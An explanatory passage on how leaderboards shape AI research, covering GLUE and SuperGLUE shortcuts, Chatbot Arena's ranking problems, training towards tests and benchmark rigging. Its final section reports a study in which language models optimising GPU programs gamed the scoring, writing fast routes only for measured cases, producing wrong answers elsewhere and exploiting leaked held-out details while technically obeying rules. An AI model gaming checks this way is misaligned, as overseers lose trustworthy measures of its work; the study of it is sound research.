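That argument is convincing for large differences in accuracy but less useful near the top of a leaderboard. In Recht and colleagues' tests, NASNet was fourth on the original photographs, 0.4 points behind the leader, but came first on the new ones, where the former leader dropped to third. Better labels also shrink some gains. ConvNeXt-L's lead over ResNet-152 fell from 6.1 points to 3.8 when Liu and colleagues scored the networks on a relabelled version of ImageNet that accepts several correct labels per photograph.

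When distribution shift is mild, a network with clearly higher ImageNet accuracy will probably also be more accurate on new photographs, and often on corrupted ones, but its accuracy on these images has to be measured. In Tang and colleagues' study, three of the five most accurate networks were also among the five with the best corruption scores.

The same conclusion does not follow for adversarial attacks. None of the five most accurate networks in that study was among the five that best resisted AutoAttack, and even whether ResNets or ViTs were more robust depended on which attack Tang and colleagues used. Anyone who expects adversarial attacks has to test the network against attacks designed for it.

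## 2018 to 2022: language understanding leaderboards

The best-known rankings of language models combined several tasks, so they covered more than ImageNet's single accuracy measure. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), short for General Language Understanding Evaluation, combined nine existing English tasks. Two involve a single sentence. In one, the model decides whether the sentence is grammatical, and in the other, whether a film review is positive. In the remaining seven, the model compares two texts, for example to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. In MultiNLI, the largest inference task, the model decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither.

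Teams uploaded their models' answers to a website, which calculated the scores. If there are T tasks, task t has Mₜ metrics, and a model gets sₜₘ on metric m, then

score = (1/T) · Σₜ (1/Mₜ) · Σₘ sₜₘ

Each task counts equally, however small it is. One of the nine has 146 test examples and another has 391,000.

Reporting GLUE results soon became almost compulsory. Dehghani and colleagues checked the papers with more than 500 citations on improving pre-trained language models, which first learn from large amounts of unlabelled text. Every one of these papers reported GLUE results. This shows that authors had to report the results, but not how much of their work was aimed at improving them. Dehghani and colleagues also argue that GLUE's many tasks that compare two texts favoured transformers, which can process both texts together. Doing so is often too slow at scale, such as when a search engine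 has to compare a query with millions of documents.

### How soon models passed the human baselines

| System | GLUE score |
|---|---|
| Best baseline without pre-training beyond single words | 63.7 |
| GPT (2018) | 72.8 |
| BERT (2018) | 80.2 |
| Best on 24 May 2019 | 83.9 |
| Best in early July 2019 | 88.4 |
| Human estimate | 87.1 |

Nangia and Bowman (2019) estimated human performance on GLUE in *Human vs. Muppet* by paying non-experts to learn each task from brief instructions and 20 examples. They called the estimate conservative, and models overtook it within 15 months of the benchmark's release.

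Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019), in *SuperGLUE*, responded with a harder benchmark of eight tasks. They kept GLUE's two hardest and added others that people found manageable and BERT found difficult. Humans scored 89.8, and the best of the new benchmark's own baselines scored 71.5. The gap lasted about 19 months. On 29 December 2020 a model from Microsoft with 1.5 billion parameters scored 89.9, according to *DeBERTa* (2020), and by 6 January a combination of several such models had reached 90.3. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) cautioned that a higher average did not mean a higher score on every task. The single model's results show how much that matters (where a task has two metrics, the table gives their average):

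| Task | Humans | DeBERTa | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ: yes/no questions about a passage | 89.0 | 90.4 | +1.4 |
| CB: whether a text supports a clause within it | 97.4 | 96.1 | −1.3 |
| COPA: choosing a cause or an effect | 100.0 | 96.8 | −3.2 |
| MultiRC: questions with several correct answers | 66.9 | 76.0 | +9.1 |
| ReCoRD: filling in a missing name in a news story | 91.5 | 94.3 | +2.8 |
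| RTE: inference | 93.6 | 93.2 | −0.4 |
| WiC: whether a word has the same sense twice | 80.0 | 76.4 | −3.6 |
| WSC: what a pronoun refers to | 100.0 | 95.9 | −4.1 |

Humans scored higher than DeBERTa on five of the eight tasks. DeBERTa led overall because of MultiRC, where one of the two metrics gives credit only if every answer to a question is right, which humans achieved on 51.9% of questions. Without MultiRC, humans would have led by 1.2 points. DeBERTa's overall lead of 0.1 points is equivalent to about one more correct answer among the 146 pronoun questions in WSC.

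The human scores are also imprecise. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) notes that the RTE score comes from five workers voting on each of 100 test examples. A score from such a small sample could easily be off by two or three points by chance. The date on which models "passed" humans therefore means very little, although the models had improved a great deal.

### Techniques for raising the GLUE score

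Part of the improvement came from techniques fitted to particular tasks. Dehghani and colleagues write that once a benchmark is a few years old, its leading entries depend on accumulated know-how that a new method may be unable to use. Researchers called these techniques the "standard GLUE tricks" in GLUE's case. One was to train a model on MultiNLI, which has 393,000 training pairs, before training it on RTE, which has only 2,500.

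In WNLI, GLUE's version of the pronoun task, training sentences reappeared in the development set with a different hypothesis and the opposite label, so a model that memorised them did worse than chance. Many teams gave up and submitted the more common label for every example, which was right about 65% of the time. In 2019 researchers found a way to generate extra training examples, and the best accuracy rose to 90.4%. A team that had been submitting the more common label would gain 2.8 points on its nine-task average from this improvement, which was measured on 146 test examples.

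The two techniques differ in how much they helped with anything besides leaderboard scores. While preparing SuperGLUE, Wang and colleagues tested the first, extra training on MultiNLI, with BERT. It raised RTE accuracy from 71.6% to 79.0%. It also seems to have helped on a diagnostic set that did not count towards the ranking, made up of sentence pairs that experts had written to test particular features of language, such as double negation. BERT's score on this set rose from 23 to 38, where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

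### Inference without the premise

The inference tasks had a flaw that let models score well without doing any inference. To make the data, researchers showed crowd workers a premise and asked them to write one hypothesis that followed from it, one that might be true and one that had to be false. The workers took shortcuts. One contradicted a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks by writing that she was *not* taking money for her sticks. As a result, words such as "no", "never" and "nothing" became signs of a contradiction, whatever the premise.

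In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It correctly labelled 53.9% of MultiNLI test pairs from familiar sources and 52.3% of pairs from new ones, compared with about 35% for always choosing the most common label. It correctly labelled 67.0% of pairs in SNLI, an older dataset made in the same way.

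They then called a test pair easy if this classifier had got it right and hard if not, and tested three leading models on both kinds. These are the results for MultiNLI's familiar sources:

| Model | All pairs | Easy pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 72.0% | 85.3% | 55.8% |
| ESIM | 74.1% | 86.2% | 59.3% |
| DIIN | 77.0% | 87.6% | 64.1% |

Gururangan and colleagues conclude that the models relied heavily on these clues and that researchers had overestimated progress. The level of the scores was indeed too flattering. The differences between models tell a better story, though. From DAM to DIIN, accuracy rose by 8.3 points on the hard pairs and by only 2.3 on the easy ones, so the gains did not come mainly from exploiting the clues better. (There was also more room to improve on the hard pairs.)

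Later models may have relied on the hypothesis less. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) took models trained on complete MultiNLI pairs and removed the premise at test time. BERT and two newer transformers scored between 35% and 36%, the same as always choosing the most common label, while an older recurrent network scored 45%. This does not prove that BERT ignores clues in the hypothesis when it has the premise, because a model may behave differently when half its input is missing.

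### HANS and word overlap

BERT had another shortcut. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models answered "entailment" whenever the words of the hypothesis all appeared in the premise. They built a test set called HANS, in which this rule gives the right answer half the time. One of the pairs on which it fails is

- Premise: The senators mentioned the artist.
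- Hypothesis: The artist mentioned the senators.

BERT labelled 84% of MultiNLI test pairs correctly but got every pair of this type wrong. HANS tests three versions of the shortcut, in which the hypothesis reuses the premise's words in any order, repeats a continuous stretch of the premise, or repeats a complete phrase or clause from it.

| Model | MultiNLI | HANS, shortcut right | HANS, any order, shortcut wrong | HANS, continuous stretch, shortcut wrong | HANS, complete phrase, shortcut wrong |
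|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPINN | 67% | 93–96% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| DAM | 72% | 97–100% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 98–100% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| BERT | 84% | 95–99% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

Guessing would give 50%. The sentences were harder than usual for people too, but crowd workers got 76% right and did about equally well whether or not the shortcut worked. Three linguists averaged 97%.

Training on MultiNLI did little to steer models away from the word-overlap rule. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 training pairs that fit the rule and 261 that contradict it. The test pairs came from the same process, so a team that stopped its model from relying on the rule could expect hardly any improvement in its score.

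They also retrained the models after adding 30,000 sentence pairs built like those in HANS, equal to about 8% of the original training set. BERT's accuracy on HANS rose to 100%, and its accuracy on MultiNLI went from 84.1% to 84.4%. BERT's failure therefore fits the neglect claim much better than the claim that higher scores make other properties worse, because a fairly easy change to the data fixed it without lowering the score.

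Some models lost more accuracy on MultiNLI. DAM, which ignores word order and so cannot tell the senators' sentence from the artist's, fell from 72.4% to 66.0%, and SPINN fell from 67.0% to 63.9%. The side effect of such a change depends on the model, as it did in the image classifier experiments.

Despite BERT's 100% score, the added data was also only a partial fix. When McCoy and colleagues left certain sentence types out of the added data, BERT did well on some of them (97% on one) but still got 0% on others. On another researcher's test of comparisons with overlapping words, the added data raised BERT's accuracy from 28% to 73% for short sentences but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

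### The diagnostic set and deliberate attacks

SuperGLUE kept GLUE's expert-built diagnostic set in a slightly simplified form. Its organisers asked teams to submit answers to this set but left the results out of the average score. The set therefore measures a property that did not affect teams' overall scores during the competition.

| System | SuperGLUE score | Diagnostic score |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 69.0 | 23 |
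| BERT with extra training on related tasks | 71.5 | 38 |
| DeBERTa, several models combined | 90.3 | 67 |
| Humans | 89.8 | 77 |

DeBERTa's diagnostic score comes from *How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (2021), which expresses results as a share of human performance. DeBERTa closed the whole gap between BERT and humans on the ranking, and about four fifths of the gap on the diagnostic set, which did not count towards the ranking. However, the diagnostic set is a fairly easy case for an unscored property, because it tests inference, which SuperGLUE also scored.

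*How not to Lie with a Benchmark* recalculated the SuperGLUE ranking with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven results, and put humans back in first place, with DeBERTa at 98.7% of their level. Humans regain the lead because the recalculation also counts two properties that the ranking left out, which are tested by the diagnostic set and a gender bias set. The choice of mean has little to do with it, since DeBERTa's geometric mean on the eight ranked tasks alone would be 100.9% of the human level.

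*Adversarial GLUE* (2021), or AdvGLUE, set a harder test by applying 14 kinds of deliberate attack to GLUE tasks. Changing a single word can change the correct answer, so crowd workers checked the altered examples. Language models of the time performed poorly on them, so three years of competition on GLUE had evidently not produced robust models. However, AdvGLUE has no results from before GLUE, so it can't show that robustness fell.

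### A leaderboard's preferences and a user's

The economic model at the start described the teams that build language models. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020), in *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, instead compare what a ranking rewards with what the people who use the models want. They treat both the leaderboard and the practitioner as consumers of models, and ask how much each would gain from a given model. (They admit that this is an odd way to describe a leaderboard.) The leaderboard's utility depends only on rank:

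U(leaderboard) = g(rank)

where a better rank never lowers g. A practitioner's utility depends on several properties:

U(practitioner) = h(accuracy, speed, size, robustness, fairness, …)

where an improvement in any of them never lowers h. The exact shape of h varies from person to person. A developer of multiplayer games, for instance, may care more about speed than a researcher does.

The difference matters even for accuracy. Suppose a simple model gets 78% on some task, a recurrent network 81% and a large transformer 92%. A small, fast model with 85% might suit many practitioners best, but a team competing for first place has no reason to build it because it would rank second. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky point to SNLI's leaderboard, where most entries had a great many parameters and more than 85% accuracy.

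Ethayarajh and Jurafsky conclude that leaderboards have produced accurate models at the expense of efficiency, fairness and robustness. Their own examples support a weaker claim, because researchers did build more efficient models, such as DistilBERT, which is 40% smaller than BERT and 60% faster and keeps 97% of its language understanding. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky say that practitioners wanted such models, and they expect that there would have been more of them if rankings had rewarded efficiency. That is plausible, but they have no comparison with a field whose rankings did reward it. They also say that leaderboards do not necessarily encourage brittle or biased models, but that such models are a common side effect of rewarding so few properties.

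They propose requiring teams to report figures such as model size, energy use and speed, so that each user can re-rank the models by their own priorities. But a reported figure can still mislead, as SuperGLUE's gender-bias test shows. The test measures how often a model gives the same answer when only a pronoun's gender changes, so a model that gives the same answer to everything would score 100%. BERT scored 97.8% but got only 51.7% of the answers right.

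### Dynabench and HELM

One way to change the incentive is to keep changing the test. In *Adversarial NLI* (2019), Nie and colleagues asked people to write hypotheses that a current model would get wrong, trained a stronger model with the new examples, and repeated this over three rounds. *Dynabench* (2021) applied this method to several tasks on a public platform. If a model relies on a shortcut in one round, people can write examples that exploit it in the next, so the team has a reason to fix it.

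However, the method ties the test to the weaknesses of whichever model was then current. Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025), in *In Benchmarks We Trust ... Or Not?*, report the objection that such examples may no longer represent the task. A model could do well on them and still fail on ordinary text, or the reverse. Also, not everyone used Dynabench to keep updating a test as models improved. *Dynatask* (2022) describes one group that used Dynabench's leaderboard and model-testing service without collecting data there, and another project that hosted a leaderboard for many altered inference datasets. The second project's leaderboard does make robustness count, but with a fixed test.

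In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) tested models under the same conditions and, where possible, reported seven kinds of result for each task: accuracy, calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. To measure robustness, they made small changes to the text, such as typing errors, and counted a model's worst result on each example.

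Accuracy and robustness were strongly correlated across models. The most accurate model was not always the most robust, however, and on some tasks a model lost much of its accuracy when the text changed. Su and colleagues had reported that more accurate image classifiers were more fragile under attack, but there was no such general pattern here.

This fits mutual benefit better than conflict, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. A model that gets the original text wrong will rarely get credit for robustness, so the two scores would rise together even if greater accuracy did not protect a model against changes to the text. Effective robustness, which measures robustness beyond what accuracy predicts, would be more informative. Larger models also had more data and computing power, which could improve both scores. Typing errors that were not chosen to fool a particular model are also more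 like natural corruption, such as fog in a photograph, than like an attack.

The correlation doesn't show whether developers neglected robustness, because robustness could rise with accuracy even if they ignored it, as happened with corrupted photographs.

### Shortcuts after SuperGLUE

After models passed the human baseline on SuperGLUE, researchers had less to gain from competing on it, but they continued to compete on other benchmarks. This is therefore a weak test of what happens without a ranking, as was the end of the ImageNet contest.

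Gevers and colleagues cite two studies from 2024, five years after HANS, in which newer language models still used word overlap as a shortcut in inference tasks. These studies are now dated and do not show how often the most recent models do the same.

When a newer model does better on such a test, its greater size may be one reason. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the rise in GLUE scores to larger models, more computing power and more data, along with better designs. The same may be true of HANS. BERT did best on two of the three difficult sets, and it was the only one of the four models pretrained on a huge body of text. McCoy and colleagues could not tell whether BERT did better because of its design or because of the additional text.

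Contamination occurs when test material gets into the training data. Gevers and colleagues report that it affects popular benchmarks in widely used collections of training text. HANS is especially exposed because its data and the sentence patterns behind them are both public. A model can score highly on HANS without training on any test items, since BERT reached 100% after training on new sentences built from the same patterns.

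A third possibility is that developers now train on examples collected to fool earlier models, as Dynabench encourages. This can produce a real improvement, but on the original test it looks the same as contamination. BERT's results on long and short comparisons suggest that researchers could tell the two apart by testing the model on sentences where it could use the same shortcut but whose pattern was not in its training data.

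## 2023 to 2026: chatbot rankings and training towards the test

GLUE and SuperGLUE could score models automatically because every question had a known right answer. Many requests to chatbots, such as one for a wedding speech, have no right answer. Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023 and is now called LM Arena, ranks models by users' votes. A visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) calls it the de facto standard for comparing chatbots. Its audit covers two million of these contests and 243 models, from January 2024 to April 2025.

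### How Chatbot Arena ranks models

Counting each model's share of wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. The Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model i a positive strength πᵢ and assumes that

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

A program then finds the strengths that make the actual votes most probable. If A has a strength of 4, B of 2 and C of 1, A should beat B in two thirds of their contests, B should beat C in two thirds, and A should beat C in four fifths. The Arena can therefore place A above C even if no visitor has compared them. The published score is a logarithm of the strength, on a scale where a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the votes.

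The method requires the contests to be a fair sample and the prompts to stay similar over time, but the prompts have changed considerably. Russian prompts, for example, grew from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. Meanwhile, Singh and colleagues found that the Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models to visitors, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. A model that is good at Russian but was removed early never gets the votes that would have raised its score. In a simulation with four models and a gradual change of task, removing one model halfway through changed the final ranking. The Arena dropped 80% of closed models and almost 90% of those that anyone can download, so the problem affects open models somewhat more.

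### Testing many versions in private

The audit's best-known finding is that the Arena let some developers enter several unnamed versions of a model and publish only their preferred version's score. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta in March 2025 alone, shortly before it released its Llama 4 models. They also counted ten from Google between January and March, and none from any academic laboratory.

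Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even when every version is equally good. Suppose that 27 versions have the same true strength and that each score contains an independent random error with standard deviation σ. The highest score is then too high, on average, by

σ · E[max(Z₁, …, Z₂₇)] ≈ 2.0 · σ

where each Z is a draw from the standard normal distribution. With two versions the excess is about 0.6σ and with ten about 1.5σ, so most of the benefit comes from the first few.

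Singh and colleagues entered Aya-Vision-8B twice under different names. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them, and each score had a margin of error of about ±21 points. If these are the usual 95% intervals, σ is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical versions would score about 21 points too high.

A 21-point lead means winning about 53% of the votes, an advantage few users would notice. It can still decide which model ranks first, and is more likely to as scores get closer. Raman and colleagues found that the gap between the Arena's leader and the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53% between July 2024 and September 2026, and the gap to the fiftieth by 66%.

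The versions a developer tests differ from one another, so picking the highest score also tends to pick a version that voters really do prefer. If the true strengths vary as much as the measurement error does, the best of 27 scores will be about 30 points above the average, and half of that lead will reflect real strength. That half is not a ranking error, although a developer who enters only one version has no chance to find a stronger one. Singh and colleagues simulated versions with different strengths, but the figures in their paper are inconsistent. It reports a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Their live test is more informative. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, a wider gap than chance alone would usually produce.

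LM Arena disputed the audit. It replied that all developers were welcome to submit models, and that one developer's choice to test more versions than another did not make the ranking unfair. That answers the charge of favouritism, if every developer knew about private testing, but not the statistical point, since the highest of several noisy scores is too high no matter who was allowed to enter. The excess does shrink as the released model collects new votes. (Most of the audit's authors work for Cohere, which competes on the ranking, and they say so in the paper.)

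A further problem with Llama 4 was that Meta entered an experimental version in the rankings, tuned for conversation and substantially different from the model it released (Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin, 2026, *The Trust Paradox*). New votes on that version, however many, would not have measured how good the released model was.

Rankings with fixed questions also overstate the winners' scores, because a model can be lucky in which questions the test contains. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimates the size of this overstatement for 14 language-model benchmarks. Correcting for it changes the top score by more than one percentage point on seven of them. On 12, the evidence is too weak to separate the leader from at least one competitor. Halving the overstatement takes about four times as many test questions.

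### Length and formatting

People may vote for an answer because it looks thorough. In 2024 the Arena's organisers Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang tried to separate presentation from content in *Does Style Matter?*. They added a term for style to the Bradley-Terry model:

log-odds that A beats B = (βA − βB) + γ · (zA − zB)

Here β is the logarithm of a model's strength, z describes an answer's length and its use of headings, lists and bold type, and γ is the weight voters give these features. The program can estimate γ because each model's answers vary in length.

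Suppose two models are equally good, but one always writes longer answers and wins 56% of the votes as a result. The original formula gives it a lead of about 42 points, while the new one attributes those points to length. In the real data, length had by far the largest effect of the features measured. After the correction, GPT-4o mini dropped in the ranking and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

The correction has two weaknesses. Longer answers are sometimes better because they contain more useful detail, and the formula then takes away credit that a model deserved. It also covers only the features that someone thought to measure, which don't include flattery. Still, the correction points to a property, brevity, that the ranking didn't score and could damage. Many people want short answers, but on the uncorrected Arena a developer could expect to gain votes by making answers longer.

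### Training on the Arena's own prompts

Developers can partly prepare for the questions that Arena visitors make up, because some questions repeat. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 came back word for word in January 2025. A company that runs its own model receives every prompt the Arena sends it, whereas a developer whose model runs on someone else's servers can request only 20% of the data. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models together accounted for less than a third.

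To measure how much such data help, Singh and colleagues further trained three copies of a seven-billion-parameter base model, varying only the share of training data that came from the Arena. They tested each copy on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult English prompts from Arena users, with GPT-4o judging its answers against those of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They checked other abilities with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 academic and professional subjects.

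| Share of training data from the Arena | Wins on ArenaHard | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The widely quoted gain of 112% is relative. The model's win rate against Llama rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, so it went from losing about three times out of four to winning about half the time. That is a large effect for a change of data alone, although an AI judge measured it and the Arena's human voters might have reacted less strongly.

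Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains were specific to the Arena and did not carry over to general ability. The MMLU figures support that conclusion, but they are weak evidence of harm. Accuracy fell by 2.1 points with a moderate amount of Arena data and by only 0.6 with the largest amount. If the data were steadily displacing knowledge, accuracy should have fallen further as more was added. Each figure also comes from a single training run. Training towards the ranking probably had little effect on MMLU accuracy in either direction.

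### Training on the test task

Nobody in that experiment trained on ArenaHard's own questions. Training on the test task means using what is known about a test to choose training material, without including the test's questions. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* credits the concept to Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt. A developer who expects to be judged on MMLU might add thousands of other multiple-choice exam questions to the training data. Unlike contamination, this leaves no copied questions to find, and it isn't cheating. Practice with exam questions may help a model answer real ones, much as extra inference examples had helped BERT.

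Training towards the test makes models hard to compare. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024), Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared older and newer language models on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Newer models scored higher than older ones trained with the same amount of computation, which suggested that developers had found better ways to build them. But when the researchers gave every model the same additional training on material resembling the test, the newer models' advantage largely disappeared.

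Giving two models the same training before comparing them can show how much of the gap between their scores came from earlier practice. Suppose model X has never practised a task and scores 60%, while model Y has practised it a lot and scores 70%. After the same further practice, X scores 72% and Y, which had little left to learn from it, scores 71%. The original 10-point gap was therefore mostly due to Y's earlier practice.

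The result is good evidence that developers' training had moved towards the tasks on well-known tests, as we would expect if rankings influence what developers work on. Some of the movement may have had other causes, because users also want chatbots that can answer questions and do arithmetic. Language models could still have been improving, since newer models often use far more computation and the comparison deliberately removed that advantage. The models compared are also now more than two years old.

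### The leaderboard as a game

A developer who expects competitors to prepare for the test has a reason to do the same. *Leaderboard Incentives* (2026) treats this as a two-stage game. First, the benchmark's designer chooses how to evaluate the models. Then all the developers decide, at the same time, how much of their post-training (the later stages of training) to devote to improvements that help only on this benchmark. Each model has a quality that nobody observes directly, and this training raises its score above what that quality would earn.

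The paper proves that with current benchmarks the developers' game has no Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no player could gain by changing only their own. For example, two models might deserve scores of 70 and 68, with first place adding 10 to a developer's payoff and each extra point subtracting 1.

1. If neither developer prepares, the weaker one can buy slightly more than two points and win.
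2. The stronger one then buys a little more to get back in front, and the two keep outbidding each other.
3. Once the stronger model reaches 78, the weaker developer would have to spend more than first place is worth, and gives up.
4. The stronger developer is now paying for eight points that it no longer needs, so it stops, and the weaker one can win again.

No pair of budgets is stable. *Leaderboard Incentives* offers this kind of instability as one explanation for why developers prepare in ways outsiders can't see.

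The proposed remedy, tune-before-test, is for the designer to give every model the same training on the task before scoring, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did in their experiment. Preparing in advance then gives a model much less advantage, because its rivals get the same practice. Under conditions the paper describes as mild, the game has exactly one equilibrium, in which the ranking follows latent quality.

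This result is useful to benchmark designers, but they must be able to train every entrant, which companies with closed models may not permit, and must have suitable material for each task. The game also gives each model a single latent quality, whereas the model of divided effort has separate properties that may compete. A ranking could therefore match true ability at the task perfectly and still give developers no reason to work on resistance to attack.

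### How many tasks a developer has to rig

A developer could go further and train on the test sets themselves. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* examines how many of a benchmark's tasks the developer would have to train on to reach first place. The paper treats the ranking as an election in which each task is a voter and each model is a candidate, so training on a task amounts to bribing a voter.

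When the ranking uses the average score, the answer follows from simple arithmetic. If there are m tasks, the target model's average is Δ below the leader's, and G₁ ≥ G₂ ≥ … are the largest gains available on individual tasks, the developer needs the smallest k for which

G₁ + G₂ + … + Gₖ ≥ m · Δ

On a 57-subject test, a model that trails by an average of 10 percentage points must gain 570 points across all subjects to catch up. If it scores 40% on each of its ten weakest subjects, raising those to 100% would be enough to close the gap.

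Other ranking rules are harder to rig. Under mean win rate, a model's result on a task is the share of models that it equals or beats, so a huge gain on a task counts only for the competitors it overtakes. For two well-known benchmarks, the table gives the number of tasks that the median model would need:

| Ranking rule | MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) |
|---|---|---|
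| Average score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Majority of tasks against every other model | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

These figures assume that training on a task raises the score to 100% and harms nothing else, which is generous to the developer. But the median model is also far from the top, and a model already near first place needs less help. With the average score, 14% of the models on MMLU could take first place by training on five subjects or fewer, compared with 5% under mean win rate. (With only 22 models, that is about three compared with one.)

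The paper also proves that finding the set of tasks that takes the least effort to cheat on under mean win rate is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. This offers little protection in practice, since standard software found the exact answers for both benchmarks. A better reason to use mean win rate is that the developer has to cheat on most of the test, which takes more effort and is easier to detect. But under mean win rate, a model's place can depend on which other models are in the ranking. Partly for that reason, HELM's organisers, who originally used mean win rate, switched to average scores in their 2025 ranking.

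### Whether chatbot rankings direct effort

The evidence so far concerns what developers could gain. Sadeghi and colleagues instead asked eight computer scientists how they use language-model rankings. All three who work on language processing said that reviewers expected them to compare their methods with the best available models. None of the five who work in other areas, such as human-computer interaction or systems and privacy, reported this pressure. All eight distrusted the rankings, and seven chose models mainly on colleagues' recommendations.

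The pressure affects researchers differently, and there is some demand for properties that the rankings don't score. One of the language researchers looked for subjects that the rankings cover badly, because those leave room for new work. The systems and privacy researchers wanted measurements of robustness to attack, which the rankings they saw didn't include, and seven of the eight participants wanted to know what each model costs to use. The participants were mostly doctoral students and were all recruited through one university and its contacts, so the study can show that these attitudes exist but not how common they are.

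The Arena's records are more useful as evidence about the companies that build the models. The Arena publishes separate scores for categories such as coding, mathematics and creative writing. Raman and colleagues measured how far each developer trailed the leader in a category before a release, and how much its next model improved there. Developers improved by about 4.8 points more for every additional 10 points they had trailed by. Of the 12 developers with enough releases to analyse, 10 improved more in the categories where they had been further behind.

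That pattern hasn't made all chatbots much the same. In 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category, the developer stayed above or below its expected level in every quarter. Cohere's models, for instance, were consistently better at creative writing than their overall strength would suggest. The Arena scores all of these categories, so the data show how developers divide their work among scored properties, but not what happens to unscored ones.

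### Programs improved against a score

A better test of what happens to unscored properties would measure one in the same object before and after optimisation. Gallego (2026) did this in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, using computer programs instead of chatbots. Three language models, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, tried to speed up small programs for a graphics processor. Each of the 22 tasks, drawn from scientific computing and cryptography, started with a working but slow program.

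In every round, a model proposed a new version of the program. The test system ran it on a few measured cases, such as three grid sizes, and scored it by

S = (f₁ · f₂ · … · fₙ)^(1/n)

where f is the program's speed on a case as a fraction of the fastest that the hardware allows. If any answer was wrong, the score was zero. A new version replaced the old one only if it scored higher. After 10 to 15 rounds, Gallego ran the winner once on a held-out case that had played no part in the scoring, such as a different size. The instructions required programs to work for all cases, and nobody asked the models to exploit the test.

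In 53 runs, the final program was at least 5% faster than the original on the measured cases. In 37 of these, the improvement carried over to the held-out case. In the other 16 it did not, for reasons that Gallego identified one by one:

| What went wrong | Runs | Example | Speed on measured cases | Speed on held-out case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamed: the program is fast only on the measured cases | 9 | A step in a cryptographic proof (Opus 4.7) | 8.14 times the original | 0.90 times |
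| Gamed: the program gives wrong answers elsewhere | 2 | Another cryptographic task (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 36.5 times | Wrong answer |
| Overfitted: the method suits only the measured kind of data | 3 | Sorting numbers into groups (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 6.87 times | 1.02 times |
| Benign: the held-out case had no room for improvement | 2 | A wave simulation (Opus 4.7) | 1.26 times | 1.00 times |

In the first example, every measured case used polynomials of degree 2. Opus 4.7 wrote a fast route for degree 2, which it described as "the benchmark case", and left a slow general route for everything else, including the held-out case, which had degree 3. The rules forbade programs with values such as the degree built in, but the program technically obeyed them because it read the degree while running and then chose the route. In another program, Opus 4.7 rewrote a shared routine instead of adding a separate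 route. This doubled the speed on the measured cases, but the held-out case used the routine so heavily that the program ran at a third of its original speed.

The overfitted program in the table relied on numbers being spread evenly over the groups, as they were in the measured data, and lost almost all of its advantage when most numbers fell into a few groups. The overfitted programs don't single out particular cases. In the benign cases, the new program is a real improvement. The wave simulation was already running at 97% of the hardware's limit on the held-out case, so no program could have run much faster.

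A program can fail to transfer without getting worse, so such failures alone don't show that unscored properties decline. By Gallego's figures, 12 of the 16 programs that failed to transfer did worse on the held-out case than the program they started from, ten because they were slower and two because they were wrong. The other four stayed about the same. Optimising the score therefore damaged unmeasured performance in 12 of 53 runs and improved it in 37. On one task, the improved programs ran 4.8 to 27 times faster on the held-out case.

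The number of gamed programs is probably too low, though, because the instructions for three tasks revealed the held-out case by mistake. Four winning programs included a special route for that case and passed the test, so they count among the 37 successes. Gallego repeated these tasks with and without the revealing information and changed nothing else. Without it, all four special routes disappeared, and one program's speed on the held-out case dropped from 2.31 times the original to 0.68 times. This comparison is the most rigorous part of the study because it establishes that the revealed information caused the special routes.

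Gallego also calculates how far a score can be trusted after it has guided a search. If a search has received k bits of information from N randomly chosen test cases, and scores can vary over a range B, then with probability 1 − β the true quality of the winner is no more than r below its measured score, where

r = B · √( ((k + 1) · ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / (2N) )

If each of ten rounds reveals only whether the new version beat the old one, k = 10. With three test cases and 95% confidence, r is then 1.33 times the whole range, so the formula guarantees nothing. Reducing r to a tenth of the range takes about 530 test cases. The models in the experiment also received detailed timings, which would raise the number of test cases needed to about 67,000. The formula gives a worst case, and most of the winners were sound, but it shows why a separate held-out test is so valuable.

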